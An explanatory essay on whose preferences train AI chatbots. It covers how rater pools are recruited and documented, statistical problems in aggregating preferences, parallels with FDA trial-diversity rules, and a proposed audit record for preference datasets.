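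It is debatable whether medium is the wrong answer. In this framework, a large difference in reward means someone chooses very consistently. Averaging rewards therefore gives more influence to decisive people, who may not care more about the outcome than hesitant people do. A voting rule doesn't need to compare how strongly different people feel.

Shirali and colleagues have a technical argument for averaging. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so the data can't reveal the absolute level of anyone's reward. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group would then depend on numbers that nobody can measure. Averages avoid the problem because adding points to all of one group's rewards raises every answer's average equally. (The robust lottery from the HUMAINE data avoids it in another way, by comparing groups' win rates instead of their rewards.)

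Pooled training has a second weakness, which is harder to defend. The ranking it produces depends on how often each answer appears among the candidates, even with unlimited data. In another example from the paper, two equally sized groups disagree about the first two of three answers. When the third answer's share of the candidates rises from 2% to 4%, the first two swap places, although no rater's preferences have changed. A developer who offers raters a more varied set of answers may therefore change the order of the existing ones.

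Something similar happened with real survey data. Pew had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers used the answers of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else to estimate each group's rewards for the four possible responses, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third response highest, although it was no group's favorite, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" highest. A moderate change in how often each response appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question to illustrate the problem and had to assume a formula linking rewards to answers, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

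More data can't fix this if the choices are anonymous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average reward without some information about the raters. Two hypothetical populations show why. In the first, 10% of people prefer X to Y by ten points, and the other 90% prefer Y by 0.2 points. Raters choose X about 50.5% of the time, and its average reward is 0.82 points higher than Y's. In the second, 10% prefer Y by ten points and 90% prefer X by about 0.25 points. Raters again choose X about 50.5% of the time, but Y's average reward is 0.78 points higher. The two datasets look the same, so the choices alone can't show which answer has the higher average reward.

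Even a little information helps. If a dataset shows which choices came from the same person, a developer can estimate how much people vary and correct for it. Let Δ be the difference in reward between two answers for one person, Δ̄ its average over everyone, and σ″ the second derivative of the Bradley-Terry curve σ. Then

$$
P(\text{first answer wins}) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)
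$$

Ordinary pooled training uses only the first term. For medium against short summaries, Δ̄ is −0.33, and the first term predicts that medium will win 42% of the time. The correction raises the prediction to 49%, close to the true 50.3%. The developer could then see that short summaries can be better on average even when the two lengths nearly tie. This requires only a code that links each person's choices, not the raters' names or demographics.

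If a rater of every type judges every pair, a direct method such as DPO can find the best average answer, but only by learning from the pairs on which all the types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method that also uses the remaining pairs is guaranteed to find that answer. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average them, which takes more resources.

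Other researchers reject a single ranking. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that makes a model's behavior reflect opinions in proportion to their share of the population, whereas standard methods favor the most widely held ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a set of reward functions instead of one. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, about 60% of the functions should prefer it too. This doesn't require knowing who the raters are, because the method aims to reproduce the split in opinion, not how strongly each side feels.

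The choice of method interacts with the choice of raters. In preliminary tests on PRISM with simulated raters, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that a jury's make-up and its voting rule could each substantially change the outcome, especially when the jurors' preferences varied widely. A set of reward functions that reproduces a 60–40 split will also reproduce any recruitment imbalance that produced it. Each function leads to a different model, so the developer still has to decide which model answers a given user.

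## What trial sponsors and AI developers must disclose

Researchers could run these tests on PRISM because it links each rating to a profile of the rater. The companies behind commercial chatbots rarely publish such records, and few rules require them to. By contrast, the sponsor of a US drug trial (the company or institution responsible for it) must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each year how many people have enrolled, broken down by race, gender and age. An application to sell a new drug must break down safety and effectiveness results the same way. In 2022 Congress also required sponsors to set enrolment goals in advance, but that requirement had still not taken effect by September 2026.

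### A US rule that has never applied

The requirement comes from the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, or FDORA. Siddiqui and Livornese (2023), in *Under FDORA, FDA to Require Most Drug and Device Trials to Submit*, set out its terms. Sponsors of most late-stage drug trials and many device studies would have to submit a diversity action plan with three parts:

- enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity;
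- the reasons for those goals, including how common the disease is in each group;
- the steps for meeting them, such as outreach or changes to the eligibility criteria.

The FDA could waive the plan if the disease's prevalence made it impracticable, or during a public health emergency.

The FDA's draft guidance *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) defines the target population as the US patients expected to use the product. A plan for a prostate cancer drug would therefore aim to match the ages and ethnic groups of men with that disease, not those of the whole country. Sponsors would send their plans to the FDA, which would give Congress an annual aggregate report on whether trials had met their goals. The draft encourages sponsors to publish the main points of their plans but doesn't require it.

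FDA guidance is usually only advice, but Congress made the requirement for diversity action plans depend on this guidance. The requirement covers trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes a final version. Without a final version, the FDA cannot require the plans, as DiAngelo (2025) explains in *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*.

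The draft appeared in June 2024, six months late, according to Pink Sheet's *Diversity Action Plans Should Be Brief And Waiver Requests Filed Early*. In January 2025, days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, the FDA removed the draft from its website. FDA Law Blog's *Clinical Research Representation* (2025) reports that three guidance documents disappeared that month without public notice or explanation. The FDA restored them with a disclaimer after a federal court issued a temporary order on February 11. It then missed the legal deadline of June 26, 2025 for a final version, and in September 2026 its page still labelled the guidance "Draft" and "Not for implementation".

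The agency did finish a different document, the FDA's *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025). It recommends enrolling a representative population, and covers sex, race, ethnicity, age, where people live, other illnesses, organ problems, disabilities and extremes of weight. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) that it doesn't explicitly mention diversity. The longer list helps anyone worried about effect modifiers, since poor kidney function may change a drug's effect more than ethnicity does. But sponsors can ignore the recommendations, and the document doesn't start the 180-day clock.

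### Did any of this change enrolment?

No sponsor has had to submit a plan under FDORA, so nobody can know whether the law would have worked. If it had taken effect, researchers could have compared trials that opened shortly before and shortly after the start date, although some sponsors might have rushed to open trials before that date.

Sponsors voluntarily submitted several hundred diversity plans in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, according to DecenTrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026). Comparing those trials with others would be weak evidence of a mandate's effect, because sponsors who volunteer a plan may already recruit more widely. DecenTrialz also cites an industry survey in which only about a quarter of trial professionals said their organisations compared enrolled participants with the people who have the disease. DecenTrialz sells recruitment services that include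 such comparisons, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. If the survey is right, most organisations don't routinely calculate anything like a participation-to-prevalence ratio.

The limited evidence on softer measures isn't encouraging. Siddiqui and Livornese describe an FDA review of 72 drugs, biological products and devices approved in 2011. Some trials matched the patient population on age and sex, but racial minorities were scarce. The FDA followed with an action plan in 2014 and several guidance documents. After FDORA passed, BioPharm International's *Clinical Trial Diversity Continues to Face Challenges* still called progress "difficult and uneven, at best", though this is a trade magazine's judgement rather than an estimate of what the measures achieved.

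Reporting standards such as CONSORT 2025 have the more modest aim of showing who took part in a trial. CONSORT covers eligibility criteria, participant flow and participants' characteristics at the start of the trial. A trial with no patients over 75 can comply fully, but readers can see the gap, and an analyst can try to weight the results or recognise that weighting won't help.

Some AI researchers want similar standards for their own experiments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on CONSORT and other sources to set out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. Under these guidelines, each study should specify the population, task, setting and AI system to which its findings are meant to apply. The guidelines are voluntary and don't cover preference datasets, but stating the intended population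 would be just as useful for those datasets.

### What AI developers publish about raters

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines the public documentation of six model families from five companies using ten questions, including who chose the model's objectives, how the developer selected raters and whether it filtered their data. The table summarises the answers about raters, up to August 2025.

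| Model family | Early documentation | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | About 40 contractors, the screening test and a partial survey (InstructGPT) | Nothing further |
| Anthropic's Claude | US crowdworkers; 68% White, about 80% aged 45 or under | Uses several data-work platforms; describes the tasks but not the people |
| Meta's Llama | Tests of writing and of agreement with Meta's criteria; no number of raters or demographics | Nothing further |
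| Google's Gemini | Some data projects consider gender, age and ethnicity | Nothing further |
| Google's Gemma | Mentions human raters | Nothing further |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Mentions people ranking answers | Nothing further |

Even the better entries have gaps. Meta described its tests when discussing the people who wrote sample answers, so it may not have tested the people who compared answers. Meta also reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without saying how many people made them, so a reader can't tell whether a thousand people made 1,400 each or a hundred made 14,000 each.

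Chalkidis graded the documents alone, so another reader might score some of them differently, and a company may keep good records that it doesn't publish. The decline is still clear, because later documents omit even basic facts such as the number of raters. Chalkidis suggests several causes besides secrecy: newer reports concentrate on reasoning and other capabilities, companies may have little new to report about human feedback, and AI now does some of that work. The audit ends in August 2025, but according to Lambert, open models still lacked fully open preference data in 2026.

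Academic papers are often vague too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't name a specific group whose values the model should follow.

These percentages are rough. The paper reports average annotator agreement of around 85%, but the figures in its table average 70%. The sample also came from papers citing four influential works on human feedback and AI assistants, so it was bound to lean towards preferences. A paper about a training algorithm may not need to name a population, as long as whoever uses the algorithm does.

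The finding on rater numbers is the least reliable. Smart and colleagues report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the size of the rater pool and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The annotators' agreement on this question was also barely above chance (0.056 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The safer conclusion is only that many papers leave the number out.

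*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) summarises the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that affect access to jobs. These requirements, which had not yet taken effect in late 2026, include examining the assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For a preference dataset, a natural reading is that the developer should state whose preferences the labels represent. But none of the provisions the paper describes explicitly requires developers to report the number or background of raters. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act.

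### When a model does the rating

Some developers have replaced part of the raters' work with written principles and AI feedback. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the company writes a list of principles called a constitution, and a model uses it to produce training data. For example, the model can write answers that follow the principles, and the developer can train on the contrast between those answers and ones written without the principles. Other developers have a model compare two answers and use its choice in place of a rater's.

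It is hard to tell how far this has gone. Chalkidis quotes Meta's report on Llama 3, which says that most of the model's training data came from models. But that refers to training data in general, and Meta still trained a reward model on human preferences. A small set of human ratings can have a large influence if developers use it to choose which of the model's answers to keep. The documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't explain how Anthropic and OpenAI used human preference data, or whether they used any, so an outsider can't calculate what share of the preferences behind those models came from people.

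Smart and colleagues describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers justify AI feedback by calling human raters unreliable, slow or expensive. The complaint has some basis, since some of PRISM's raters were inconsistent, but being consistent doesn't make an AI judge representative. Suppose a developer trains a judge on the choices of 100 people, 62% of whom prefer a blunt answer, and the judge then labels a million similar comparisons. Treating those labels as independent opinions gives a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. The standard error for the 100 people is about five points, and more labels from the judge can't reduce it. Auditors therefore need to count the people whose choices trained the judge as well as the labels it produced.

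Written principles have one clear advantage over ratings, which is that anyone can read them. A critic can object to a published sentence much more easily than to a pattern hidden in 100,000 choices. Anthropic has made a similar argument, contrasting the explicit values in its constitution with values that human feedback determines implicitly.

Someone still has to choose the principles and apply them. Anthropic took some of Claude's principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partly because all UN member states had ratified it at least in part. Governments can agree that people deserve respect without agreeing on whether a particular joke is disrespectful. In practice, the joke's rating depends on the judging model, and two models may rate it differently. This is plausible because, in Christian and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on identical comparisons kept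 some of the differences between their base models.

The public can also help write the principles. About 1,000 Americans drafted a constitution for Collective Constitutional AI. In research cited by Chalkidis, a model trained on it showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights, which Chalkidis thinks probably came from this project, but Chalkidis found no major developer that had adopted public input as a regular method. A public constitution also needs an audit, because the people who drafted this one were all adults in one country.

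### A minimum record for an outside auditor

The proposed record below combines clinical trial practices with several of Chalkidis's questions. No developer in that audit published all of it.

| Item | What the developer records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The target population, and whether raters apply a policy or give their own opinions | Whether the pool needs to be representative, and of whom |
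| Recruitment | Vendors, countries, languages and pay; how many people in each group applied, passed, declined, quit or lost the job, and why | Where each group dropped out |
| Screening | Every test and cut-off, with the scores of people who failed | Which rules exclude which groups |
| Raters | Their number, and their age, gender, education, country, first language and other relevant traits in combination | Enrolment ratios, overlap and weights |
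| Ratings | Each choice, with a code for the rater, the prompt and all the answers on offer | How much raters differ, and which views the answers left out |
| Instructions | The full text, each revision, and which goal takes priority in a conflict | Whether raters were free to express their own views |
| Filtering | The original ratings, marks on any that the developer removed, and the method of combining the rest | Whether quality control changed the majority view |
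| AI feedback | The principles and their authors; the judging model, its prompt and the human data behind it; its share of the labels; its agreement with each group of raters | Whose judgement the AI is standing in for |
| Use | Which ratings trained which model, and how heavily they counted | Whether a skewed pool could have affected the product |

Recruitment figures are easy to overlook, but they can change which remedy a developer should choose. Suppose 1,000 people apply to be raters, including 300 aged 55 or over. Of these applicants, 400 pass the screening test, including 80 from the older group, and 300 finish the work, including 30 from the older group. A developer that published only the final pool would report that 10% of raters were 55 or over. The full figures show that 27% of older applicants passed the test, compared with 46% of younger ones, and that 38% of the older people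 who passed finished the work, compared with 84% of the younger ones. The test removed the most people and deserves scrutiny, but the gap between the age groups was wider in completion rates than in pass rates. A better rating tool might therefore help more than an easier test, as it might have for the over-55s who struggled with Community Alignment's software.

An auditor also needs to know what claim the record is supposed to support. Mukundan and colleagues propose a Validity Case, in which an institution states its claim, the evidence for it and the limits on its use. If the evidence falls short, the institution must narrow the claim, find more evidence or withdraw it. They designed it for decisions about individuals, such as hiring, but it would also suit preference data. A developer with 40 contractors and a test of agreement could claim that its labels reflect its own policy. It would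 need a different pool or a convincing correction to claim that they reflect what American adults consider harmful.

### Privacy, workers, cost and secrecy

Privacy is a serious problem for small pools. If only one of 40 raters is a Bangladeshi woman over 55, a table by age, gender and country identifies her, and a rater's own prompts may reveal much more. Developers can publish broad categories and give the detailed records only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Under the US plan for trials, the FDA similarly gets the details and Congress gets aggregate figures. PRISM went further and published ratings linked to profiles. To do the same, commercial developers would have to ask raters for consent before collecting the data, because consent is hard to get from former contractors years later.

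Detailed records could also harm workers. A manager who sees which raters often disagree might stop giving them work, and people who label violent or sexual material may not want anyone to know. An independent body could hold the key that links names to codes, so that neither the developer nor the vendor could look up an individual's answers. But Chalkidis argues that leaving raters out of the documentation hides both their contribution and their working conditions, and points to press reports since 2023 about companies outsourcing this work, mainly to poorer countries. Publishing pay rates and the number of workers in each country would reveal some of this without identifying anyone.

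The basic record should cost little, because developers already have their instructions, test scores and payment records. A ten-minute background survey of 1,000 raters at $30 an hour would cost $5,000 in wages, or 1% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller data contract. Experiments cost more. Paying 200 people who failed the screening test to work five hours each at the same rate would cost $30,000, before the vendor's fees and the cost of retraining a model. It would be reasonable to expect such experiments only from large developers, or only where the raters' opinions set the model's policy.

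Trade secrecy is the hardest objection to answer in full. Prompts and instructions can reveal what a company plans to build, and competitors could copy an expensive dataset. An auditor could inspect those items in private, but the public would then have to trust the auditor, which is difficult if the developer chose and paid for the audit. The objection is much weaker for basic facts about the raters. A rival would probably gain little from learning how many people compared answers, which countries they came from and how the developer selected them. OpenAI published most of that information about InstructGPT's raters in 2022.
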